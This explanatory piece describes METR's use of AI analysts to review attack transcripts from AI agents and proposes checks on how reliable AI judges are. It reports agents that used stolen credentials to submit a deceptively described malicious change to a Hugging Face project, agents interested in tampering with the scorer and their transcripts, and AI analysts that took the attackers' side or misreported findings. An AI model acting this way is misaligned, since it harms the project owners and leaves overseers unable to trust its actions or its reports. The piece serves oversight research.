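The METR researchers couldn't read the whole record themselves because many transcripts were millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) long. They had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol search and summarise the transcripts, and these agents produced well over a thousand pages. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also based on Sol.

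An AI judge has advantages in a fresh-eyes comparison. If each file goes to a new session, the model judges the fiftieth incident with no memory of the first forty-nine, so it can't grow tired of them. A company can keep the same version of the model and have it score the same files next year. It can also repeat each judgement many times to measure how much the scores vary.

METR found a different problem. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-looking description. The AI analyst didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked a second AI analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the agent had approval from the other agents. Approval from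 fellow attackers doesn't excuse an attack, but people make similar excuses when a group has lowered its standards together.

The analysts also made simpler mistakes. One missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR saw no sign that Sol had lied but wasn't confident it would have noticed a lie. The conclusion about the agents' motives also depends partly on these analysts. They labelled 97 of 100 agents as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions, and the researchers had no time to check the labels carefully.

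Results can also change a lot with the instructions. With a strict definition, an AI classifier found that at least 20% of agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Looser definitions, which included other kinds of tampering with the scorer, gave about 50%. If a company rewrites its instructions from one year to the next, it could mistake the effect of the new instructions for a change in its models.

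A company could measure how easily an agent's reasoning sways an AI judge by having the judge score each file twice, in separate sessions, once with only the agent's actions and once with the reasoning added. Suppose the average score falls from 7 to 4 when the reasoning is included. Some of that drop may be justified, because the reasoning might show that the agent honestly believed it had permission. But if careful human judges lower their scores only from 7 to 6 on the same files, the AI judge's extra two-point drop is evidence that it is too sympathetic.

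Having other companies' models check the scores would help, as it would with METR's list of agent incidents. Readers on LessWrong asked whether METR could have used Claude or a model with public weights, which the report doesn't make clear. Different models can still share a weakness, so the pile should include some files on which careful human judges already agree. Famous incidents are a poor choice because a model may have read about them in training and could repeat the published verdict.

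METR thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its analysts' errors, but that people couldn't have reviewed so much material in the time available. For now, it seems best to use AI to search the record and people to score what it finds. People should also read a random sample of the transcripts the AI did not flag, because otherwise they would see only the incidents it selected.
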